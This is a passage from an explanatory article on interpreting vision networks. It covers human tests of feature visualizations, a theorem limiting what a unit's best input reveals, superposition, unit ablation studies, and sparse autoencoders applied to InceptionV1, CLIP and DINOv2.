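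Photographs were more helpful than feature visualizations for every network that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested with both. The gap was smaller for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose feature visualizations were considerably more helpful than those for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers didn't test feature visualizations for vision transformers because they didn't trust any existing way of making them for these networks, so the results don't show whether feature visualizations work better or worse on transformers.

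In most of the networks, a unit's depth was a poor predictor of how easy it was to interpret. But in the two CLIP networks, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in early layers.

### Less extreme photographs

The most important result for ordinary images came from a harder version of the task. In the easy version, the strongly activating photograph was among the unit's top 200 out of about 1.28 million in the ImageNet training set. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, using less extreme pairs, with photographs taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. They kept the same reference images.

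A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99 of every 100 photographs do, yet accuracy with feature visualizations fell almost to 50% at this step. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply here and fell further at the later steps. Units that were easy in the first version did not necessarily stay easy. The scores of about 80% therefore apply only to the very few photographs that activate a given unit most strongly.

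The harder task would be unfair if a unit's very high activations formed a separate group, caused by a different pattern from the rest, because reference images from that group would not help people judge the other photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for such a group and found instead that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. What the unit responds to could still change gradually, for example from dogs' faces at the highest activations to brown fur at lower ones. In that case the problem would be the reference images rather than the task, because they would show only a small part of the unit's behaviour.

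### Scores without human judges

Human experiments are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing the roughly 7,000 units they count in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score of a unit's interpretability that correlates well with the human results. According to the visualizations published with the work, the score also reproduces the ranking of the networks from the 2023 experiment. The team checked the score's predictions in a further human study.

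*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes related measures and compares them with human judgments. One of them, "clarity", measures how easy it is to see a common theme in a unit's example images. A clear theme helps, but it doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Nine photographs of dogs have an obvious theme even if the unit responds to grass. The ranking from 2023 has a similar limit, because it comes from the easy version of the task. A score that reproduces it shows which units people can read at the extremes, but may not show which ones they can predict on ordinary photographs.

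### Does the network process the pictures as it processes photographs?

People may fail to predict what a unit does because they misread its picture or because the picture itself is misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for the second problem without human judges. They reasoned that if a feature visualization explains how a network processes photographs, the network should process the visualization in a similar way. For example, a good visualization of a cat should activate many of the same units before the final layer as photographs of cats do.

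They tested pictures for the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class and so nobody has to guess what it should respond to. For every layer before it, they compared the activations of three kinds of pair:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a photograph of a class and a feature visualization for that class

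They measured similarity by rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations from lowest to highest. It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relation. They then rescaled it as follows:

score = (s_vis − s_other) / (s_same − s_other)

Here s_vis is the average similarity between visualizations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and s_other is the average for photographs of different classes. The score is 1 when visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when they resemble them only as much as photographs of other classes do. For example, if s_same is 0.40, s_other is 0.30 and s_vis is 0.31 in some layer, the score is (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.40 − 0.30) = 0.1.

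The rescaling is necessary because the raw similarity of any two photographs differs from layer to layer. It also makes the score unstable where s_same and s_other are almost equal, so Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers in which the two differed by less than 0.01. They estimated that comparing all the photographs in the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used ten randomly chosen classes, ten visualizations for each, and a sample of the possible pairs.

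The score was around 0 through the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a visualization for the cat class was about as different from photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but the mismatch extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. The rise in similarity near the end of the network is only weak evidence for the visualizations, because the program optimised each one for a class score and the last layers are closest to that score. Similar activations there also don't prove that the network reached them in the same way.

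An ordinary shift to unfamiliar subjects is not enough to explain why the pictures fail. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the two reference points with photographs from other collections, including one that contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled each other far more than the visualizations resembled photographs of their own class. Feature visualizations may differ from the training data more than any photograph does, however, so their unfamiliarity could still be the cause.

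A score of 0 shows that the overall pattern of activity is wrong, but the picture may still contain some of what the network uses to recognise cats. The correlation covers every activation in a layer, including its position, which comes to 802,816 numbers for the first convolution. Photographs of cats and aeroplanes share some features simply because they are photographs, such as a main object near the centre. A visualization may lack these similarities but share some cat features, and the two effects could cancel out. The check also covers only class pictures made with one method for one network. It doesn't directly test pictures of hidden units, which layer-by-layer descriptions rely on.

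Passing the check would not prove that a picture is reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows, all standing on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass automatically and can mislead in the same way. Making feature visualizations more realistic may therefore improve their score without making them show what the unit detects more accurately.

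### What the best input leaves open

There is also a mathematical reason why such pictures can fail. Activation maximisation finds the input at which a function is highest, and this says little about the function's values elsewhere. Take two units with inputs a and b:

first unit: ReLU(3a + 4b)

second unit: ReLU(3a + 4b − 4.5)

Among inputs of length 1, both have the same best input, (0.6, 0.8), so a perfect feature visualization would be identical for the two. But the second unit subtracts 4.5 before ReLU and is silent for most inputs that activate the first. One might hope to tell them apart by the size of the activation, which is 5 for the first unit and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the second unit's output by 10 removes this difference too:

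| Input | First unit | Second unit | Second unit × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 0.3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit and the rescaled second unit now reach the same highest value at the same input, and both have a lowest value of 0. At (1, 0), the first still gives 3 and the second gives 0. The first responds to half of all input directions, and the second to only about 14% of them. A picture of a unit's best input can't show whether the unit is broad like the first or selective like the second.

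Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider functions whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the exact inputs that give them, which is more than a real feature visualization provides. The person then has to predict the output for some other input, using any rule they like.

Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest values guarantees an error of at most half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for a neural network about which the person knows nothing else. The person can't even be sure of telling whether the output is closer to the highest value or the lowest.

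The proof uses pairs of functions that agree at their extremes and disagree in between. A simple pair with one input x is

f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, but f stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while g rises first and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. Someone who knows only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both functions, and at x = 0.5 any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions are tiny neural networks, so the result doesn't depend on unusual mathematics.

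### Which functions escape the result?

Extra knowledge about the function can help, but only if it is very strong. The table lists the main cases Geirhos and colleagues consider.

| What the person knows about the function | Can they always predict its output closely? | Can they always tell whether it is nearer the highest or lowest value? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network, even one fitted as well as possible to some data | No | No |
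| It consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

If the person knew that the slope could never be more than 1, they could rule out f and g, which both have a slope of 2 where they rise. The function would have to be a straight line from 0 to 1, so they could predict every value. Real image classifiers can be very steep, as adversarial examples show. Training a network to resist such examples tends to make it less steep, which may be one reason why feature visualizations worked better for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one.

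Even for a weighted sum of two inputs, knowing where it is highest and lowest isn't enough to predict its value elsewhere. Consider the functions a and 1 − b, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each has its highest value, 1, at (1, 0) and its lowest, 0, at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. This happens because each input is limited separately, which pushes the best input into a corner. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by limiting the total length of the input vector instead, so a picture of a first-layer filter, before ReLU, can be fully reliable. Problems begin in deeper layers, where many ReLU steps lie between the pixels and the unit.

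### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem shows that for any picture there could be a unit whose behavior the picture fails to predict, but not that training produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this. They say a network could easily learn their counterexamples, which are simple functions, but that working out how often this happens would require solving large open problems in the theory of learning.

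Participants' success in choosing between extreme photographs is therefore compatible with the theorem, since people's way of reading the pictures may suit many trained units. Geirhos and colleagues see a difficulty in that nobody knows in advance which units it suits. The harder version of the task is more informative about typical networks than the theorem is, because it used ordinary trained units. In that version, people's predictions from feature visualizations nearly failed as soon as the photographs became slightly less extreme. A better reader than a human might get more from the same pictures, but they are usually made to help people.

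The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using the human scores from the 2023 experiment. They started gradient ascent from photographs that already activated a unit strongly and measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first few steps. For a perfectly linear unit, the direction would not change at all. Units with smaller changes tended to have higher human scores, and the rank correlation between change and score was −0.36. But a second measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, barely correlated with the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

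Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the pictures for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. A picture of floppy ears is a good reason to test a unit on spaniels and huskies, on dogs with their ears covered, and on photographs that activate it only moderately. The project page for the occlusion experiment also states that feature visualizations have an important place in the field. All these experiments used the 2017 method or close variants of it, so newer methods such as MACO might do better.

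Researchers are also often advised to look at feature visualizations together with photographs from the dataset. This can expose an obvious mistake. In one case, photographs of a spoon helped show that a supposed dog-head unit responded to a texture. But in the occlusion experiment, a mixture of the two was no better than either alone, at 67%. The theorem also extends to top-activating photographs, since two units can share the same top ten and still differ on every other image. To find out what a unit does on ordinary images, researchers have to measure its activation on them, including those that activate it weakly or not at all. Someone who controls a network can also alter its feature visualizations with almost no change in its behaviour on photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualizations.

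## Is a single unit the right thing to describe?

Pictures and labels may also fail because no single description fits the unit. Many units respond to several unrelated patterns, and information about a concept is usually spread over many units.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Freiesleben reproduces three pictures that Olah's group optimised to activate one unit, using slightly different starting images and objectives. People might see cat heads in one, car fronts in another and bee bodies in the third. Olah's group calls such a unit polysemantic. Freiesleben asks how anyone can be sure, from a few unrepresentative images, that the unit has any meaning at all.

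*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic units from multifaceted ones like the "grocery store" unit, which respond to different things that may be related. The distinction depends on judgment. For example, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, found a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer that responded to sheep, horses and cows. Those animals have three separate labels, but the unit may be detecting a single pattern, the torso of a farm animal.

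Mixed units also occur in early layers, where the patterns are simple. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) examined a unit in the second convolution that Olah's group could not categorise. The unit helps detect brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and complex stripe-like patterns. Another unit, in module 3b, responds to curves in two very different orientations.

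### Storing more features than there are dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) examines a possible reason that features share units. According to the superposition hypothesis, training can lead a network to store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, because doing so reduces the network's errors. The features then have to share units.

Take a layer with only two units and three features, for floppy ears, wheels and candles. The features can point in directions 120 degrees apart:

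- ear: (1, 0)
- wheel: (−0.5, 0.87)
- candle: (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, their directions add together. You can read out a feature by multiplying each of the layer's activations by the matching entry of the feature's direction and adding the products.

| Present in the image | Activations of the two units | Ear readout | Wheel readout | Candle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
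| Wheel | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Candle | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Ear and wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit's activation is −0.5 for both a wheel and a candle, so that value alone doesn't distinguish them. If we reverse the unit's sign and apply ReLU, it gives 0.5 for wheels and candles and 0 for ears. It would then look like a polysemantic unit, although the layer as a whole represents wheels and candles separately. The second unit's activation is 0 both for an ear and when nothing is present.

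The unwanted readouts are called interference. When one feature is present, they are all negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and only the correct feature remains. When two are present, the readouts after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features at half strength. When all three are present, the layer's activations are the same as for an empty image.

The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each feature appears independently in 1% of images. Then only about 1% of the images that contain any of the three contain more than one. If each feature appears in half of all images, the figure is 57%.

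Elhage and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. In a linear model, with no ReLU and with features of equal importance, the error behaves like

Σ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The first sum is the cost of features that the layer stores weakly or not at all. The second runs over all ordered pairs of different features and is the cost of interference. Storing our three features 120 degrees apart costs 0 + 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Storing two at right angles and dropping the third costs only 1, so superposition doesn't pay. But if ReLU follows the readout and only one feature is present at a time, the negative overlaps cost nothing. Storing all three then costs 0, and dropping one still costs 1.

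To see whether training finds such solutions, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were dense, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also gives a readout of 0.31 for each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 before ReLU removes this positive interference but lowers the correct readout to 0.69.

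A real layer has much more room. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles can grow exponentially with n. Floppy ears and candles are also absent from most photographs, so an image classifier's features are plausibly sparse.

The hypothesis also has to account for units with one clear meaning, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues point out that ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with units during training. Superposition works against this alignment. In the residual stream of a vision transformer, no such operation favours individual entries, so there is little reason to expect any one entry to have a clear meaning.

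These experiments prove that superposition can occur in small networks with artificial data, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questions the assumption that each feature corresponds to a single direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls superposition a hypothesis in 2026, but notes that researchers have found many directions much less mixed than individual neurons, and that some of these directions influence a model's behaviour.

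### How many units does it take to represent a concept?

Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single unit for a concept with a weighted combination of all the units in its layer. They used AlexNet and the Broden images, with 682 concepts that people had outlined. For each concept, they trained weights wₖ to predict which pixels belong to it:

M = σ(Σ wₖ · [unit k is above its threshold])

The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For each of 1,189 concepts, they trained a similar combination to decide whether the concept appears anywhere in an image. The table shows the share of concepts for which the combination matched or beat the best single unit on new images.

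| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it anywhere in the image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A combination of units can copy the best single unit by giving all the others a weight of zero, so it has an advantage on the training images. The result is informative because the test used new images. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few examples, where the weights overfitted, or objects that covered less than 1% of the image.

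The number of units needed varied with the task and the type of concept. In layer 5, outlining a concept worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For detection, performance on most categories stopped improving by about 50 of the layer's 256 units.

The units were also shared between concepts. In layer 1, about 15% of the units were each the best single unit for at least 20 of the outlined concepts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 682 concepts and 64 units, the average unit must be the best for about 11 concepts.

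Fong and Vedaldi see some meaning in single units. By layer 3, for about 80% of the concepts, units that matched the concept well on their own also tended to get larger weights in the combination. A description of the best unit therefore captures part of how the layer represents the concept. But that unit often failed on ordinary examples. In many images of dogs and trains, its region didn't overlap the object. Like any probe, the combinations show what information one can read from a layer, but the network may not use that information.

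### Removing units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend especially on units that respond to one class. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for huskies and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

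Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured the damage as the increase in the network's error on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the inputs that activate them most, may be misleading.

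They also found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the team removed units. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst, so better performance went along with less dependence on individual units.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and also measured accuracy for each class. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Both teams used networks trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The four units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts detected snow, mountains,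 houses and trees.

| Study | Units removed | Accuracy over all classes | Accuracy for one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One "bed" unit | 50.6% → 50.4% | Youth hostel: down 23 points |
| Bau and colleagues | The 4 most important for ski resorts | Not given | Ski resort: 81.4% → 64.0% |
| Bau and colleagues | The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.3% → 52.6% | Ski resort: 81.4% → 53.5% |

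The ski-resort figures come from a balanced test of ski resorts against all other scenes, in which guessing would be right half the time. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on other images. When they kept only the 20 units most important for ski resorts and removed the other 492, the network still scored 77.7% on ski resorts, but its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. The pattern was similar across the 365 classes, where removing the top 20 units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% for that class.

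### Why the ablation results seem to conflict

The studies measured different things. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points, so severe damage to a few classes can barely change the average. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. They also found that removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the typical effect, but the affected classes matched the units' pictures. For example, removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

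Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. Suppose two units both detect snow and the ski-resort score depends on min(1, h₁ + h₂). If both activations are 1, removing either unit leaves this value at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who removes units one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite redundancy as a reason removing single units can mislead. They note that another team, which removed units cumulatively, found selectivity beneficial.

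The experiment by Morcos and colleagues shows that a unit's class selectivity doesn't predict how much the network's overall performance depends on it. They didn't measure selectivity for features such as snow or beds, and they say their results may not apply to that kind of selectivity. The experiments by Zhou, Bau and their colleagues show that a small group of units can be crucial for one class.

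None of these experiments shows that a "snow" unit is the network's representation of snow. Removing the unit makes the network worse at recognizing ski resorts, but the unit might contribute information about something else, such as a bright background. A closer test would remove the unit and compare the effect on photographs that differ only in whether they contain snow.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out, the rest of the network learned its weights with the ablated unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a training term that rewards or penalises class selectivity. According to Freiesleben, discouraging selectivity could improve performance, while enforcing it made performance worse. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023)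 finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the data, so some units in a trained network may have mattered more earlier in training.

### The dispute over single units

Freiesleben concludes that networks may learn human concepts, but that the evidence suggests they don't represent them in single units. Even the best matches between units and concepts are weak, and one residual network had up to 37 units that matched "airplane". He also finds the 2018 ablations unconvincing, because removing a unit reduced performance on its most affected class by only about 8% on average. He expects removing all 37 airplane units would make the network only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

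Freiesleben's prediction is less certain because Bau and colleagues showed in 2020 that removing 20 of 512 units reduced accuracy on a class to near chance. But they chose those units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy, regardless of its label, so the experiment doesn't test his prediction directly. Freiesleben would accept that a unit represents a concept if it met both of his conditions, coactivation and functional role.

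He names Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest supporters of the opposing view. He says they believe that units store separate concepts, that a unit's arithmetic works like logical reasoning with those concepts, and that any network needs certain concepts to perform certain tasks. Their best example is the curve detector that one member of the group rebuilt by hand.

The two sides are closer than this summary suggests. *Zoom In* already defined features as directions, so a unit that represents one feature is only the simplest case. Olah's group also recognised at the time that polysemantic units were a serious obstacle. Elhage and colleagues, who include Olah, say that many units in InceptionV1's early layers match features cleanly, but that such units seem rare in large language models. If superposition explains the polysemantic units, Freiesleben's claim that most units don't represent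 concepts and the Olah group's claim that the network contains separable features could both be true. Researchers would then need a way to find those features' directions.

### Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models and then applied them to vision. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and computes a list of non-negative numbers fᵢ, one for each entry in its dictionary:

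fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b))

It then rebuilds the activations from the dictionary's directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many entries, and λ sets its strength. The classifier doesn't change. Dictionaries usually have more entries than the layer has units, so they have room for features in superposition.

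For the layer with ears, wheels and candles, a suitable dictionary has the three feature directions as its entries, with eᵢ = dᵢ and b = 0. The activations for a wheel, (−0.5, 0.87), give f = (0, 1, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. The dictionary recovers three separate features from two mixed units. For an ear and a wheel together, f = (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right entries are active, but x̂ = (0.25, 0.43) is half the true activations, and the squared error is 0.25.

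Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early stages of InceptionV1, up to module 3b. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many features as there were units to describe. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each image, favouring positions with large activations, and trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activations. In modules 3a and 3b, Gorton analysed only one parallel branch per module. The branch analysed in 3b was the one with 5-by-5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

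The known curve units in 3b leave gaps between the orientations they cover. Gorton tested the dictionary entries on artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some entries closely matched known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered. A complete list of the module's units would have missed the curve detectors for those orientations. Gorton also looked at photographs from ten levels of activation for each feature.

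The dictionary also split mixed units. One unit that had seemed to detect boundaries with fur on one side split mainly into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. The unit for two curve orientations split mostly into two single-curve features and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this double-curve feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features stronger, which supports the suspicion. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives these cases as examples, without counting how many units split cleanly.

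Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, tested whether such features affect a classifier's answers. He trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages that feed the final classifier of ResNet-18, a small residual network that distinguishes ten classes. For each of these averages, he reduced its final weights in proportion to how much a "church" feature contributed to it:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

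where c is the feature's contribution and α sets the strength of the change. With c = 0.4 and α = 2, for example, a weight of 1.5 becomes 0.3. Accuracy for churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes. The result was similar in a vision transformer.

Another feature responded to towers on churches and on old petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, perhaps because the network could still use other signs such as stained glass. Unexpectedly, suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy for chain saws. These experiments are good evidence that the features affect the output, but only for the last layer, where a feature's effect on the class scores is easy to calculate. With only ten classes, one feature can also stand for nearly a whole class.

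### How well do dictionary entries match human concepts?

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues compared dictionary entries with human labels on photographs. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the final-layer class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. One set of photographs showed birds, labelled for 312 attributes such as a striped breast, and the other showed everyday scenes, labelled for 80 kinds of object.

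They measured each match by the F1 score, which combines two shares, the share of active images that have the attribute and the share of images with the attribute that are active. Let TP be the number of images where the entry is active and the attribute is present, FP the number where only the entry is active, and FN the number where only the attribute is present. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

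Suppose 100 birds have striped breasts, and one entry is active for 50 of them and for 10 birds without striped breasts. Its score is 100/(100 + 10 + 50) = 0.63. A second entry is active for 40 of the remaining striped birds and for 10 more birds without stripes. Counting the attribute as detected when either entry is active raises the score to 180/(180 + 20 + 10) = 0.86.

Such combinations consistently matched the labels better than single entries did. In one test with CLIP, Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 entries per attribute, but half of the 312 bird attributes needed no more than five, and very few needed more than ten. Concepts are therefore still spread over several entries, though fewer than the number of units they were spread over in AlexNet.

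Larger dictionaries match labels better by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder. On the everyday scenes, when each object could use up to ten entries, one type of autoencoder scored 0.34 above this baseline with 256 entries and 0.40 above it with 2,048. All four types remained well below a linear probe trained directly on CLIP's activations, so the layer contains information about the attributes that the dictionaries don't isolate.

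A match may also come from something that accompanies the attribute. The top four images for a "sports ball" entry were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. To test for this, the team used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute or object, and kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. An entry for striped breasts should switch on when the edit adds stripes and off when it removes them.

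For one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's bird activations, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, but the response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size. They also checked the attributes that an edit was not supposed to change. The groups of entries matched to these attributes still switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. They consider these rates low, but the rates show that an entry can change when its attribute has not.

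Features in the dictionary can also still be polysemantic. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, give the example of a park-bench feature that also responded to grass. In one layer of the model they studied, which processes both images and text, an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.492 for consistency of meaning on images and 0.869 on text, so methods that work well for language may work less well for vision.

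### What a dictionary leaves unexplained

Every imperfect reconstruction leaves out some of a layer's activity, partly because of the sparsity penalty. If an activation has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is smallest at f = 0.9, so the entry is too weak even when its direction is right. Some newer versions avoid this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries, such as 32.

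The size of the error also doesn't show how much it matters. Take again the husky score 4h₁ − 3h₂:

| Missing from the reconstruction | Squared error | Change in the husky score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.02 | 0.7 |

The larger error has no effect on this score, while the smaller one changes it by 0.7. A dictionary can reconstruct nearly all of a layer's activity and still omit information the network needs to tell a husky from an Eskimo dog. To check for such omissions, a researcher has to replace the original activations with the reconstruction and measure how the network's answers change.

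Training the same kind of autoencoder on similar data can also produce very different dictionaries, as *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports. One reason is that different dictionaries may have almost the same loss. Suppose one dictionary has a single entry for floppy ears, and another has separate entries for spaniels' ears and beagles' ears that point in almost the same direction. If only one of those two entries is active for any image, both dictionaries have almost the same reconstruction error and the same penalty.

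In other cases the less useful description has the lower loss. Suppose ears and paws correspond to the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). For an image with both, the penalty is 2λ if each feature has its own entry, but only about 1.41λ if a single entry, with a direction of length 1, represents the combination. Training may therefore merge two features that often occur together, even though they are separate in the network.

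*Archetypal SAE* makes dictionaries more stable by building their directions from averages of real activations. A relaxed version found separate entries for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, which is more detail than a standard autoencoder gave. Stability makes results easier to reproduce, but a stable method could still produce the same wrong division every time.

The choice of activations also matters. Gorton first assumed that each feature in module 3b would lie within one branch. But when she trained an autoencoder on all the branches together, many features seemed to be spread across them, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss features or capture only part of them.

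The same problem can arise between layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of superposition across layers, where a dictionary trained on one layer would cover only part of a feature. Cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, were designed to span several layers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. It can reveal a curve detector that no single unit contains, but its dictionary doesn't include the weights that connect that detector to earlier and later layers.

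## How are the patterns of one layer built from those of the layer before?

Anyone can look up the weights that connect InceptionV1's units, but a weight means little until we know what the units at both ends respond to. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled program, where the weights are the instructions and the pictures of units work like variable names. For example, a large weight between two units becomes informative once we know that the first detects dogs' heads facing right, the second detects a head with a neck, and the weight is positive only where the head should be.

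Researchers need reliable descriptions of the units before they can interpret the weights. The most thoroughly studied example is a family of ten curve detectors in module 3b. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines what these units respond to, and *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) examines how earlier layers produce that response.

### Are they really curve detectors?

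Each of the ten units responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Cammarata and colleagues point out that calling them curve detectors involves four claims. The first is that curves cause the activation, rather than something that often accompanies them. The second is that the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The third is that they have no important second function, and the fourth is that together they cover every orientation.

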